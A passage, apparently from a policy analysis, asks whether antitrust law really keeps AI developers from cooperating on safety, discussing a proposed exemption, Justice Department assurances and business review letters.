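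If antitrust law is the main obstacle, official assurances should make companies more willing to cooperate. Woodward's offer and Kanter's comments produced no visible increase in cooperation between rivals by early December. This is a weak test, though, because Woodward had offered a meeting, the department doesn't seem to have issued its guidance yet, and the lawsuit arrived in the same few days, giving companies a reason for caution. The lawsuit didn't visibly stop the talks on SAFA, which were still going on in late September.

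Some supporters of the exemption suspect that companies use antitrust law as a pretext. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said in the sponsors' press release that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". A developer doesn't need an agreement with its rivals to publish its tests, hold back its own model or report a danger to the government. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint requests to the government.

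A company serious about a particular exchange could describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The answer might take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning but fast enough for a multiyear testing contract. If the department objected to such a contract, the companies would have a much stronger case that antitrust law was keeping them from cooperating, but no such objection is known.
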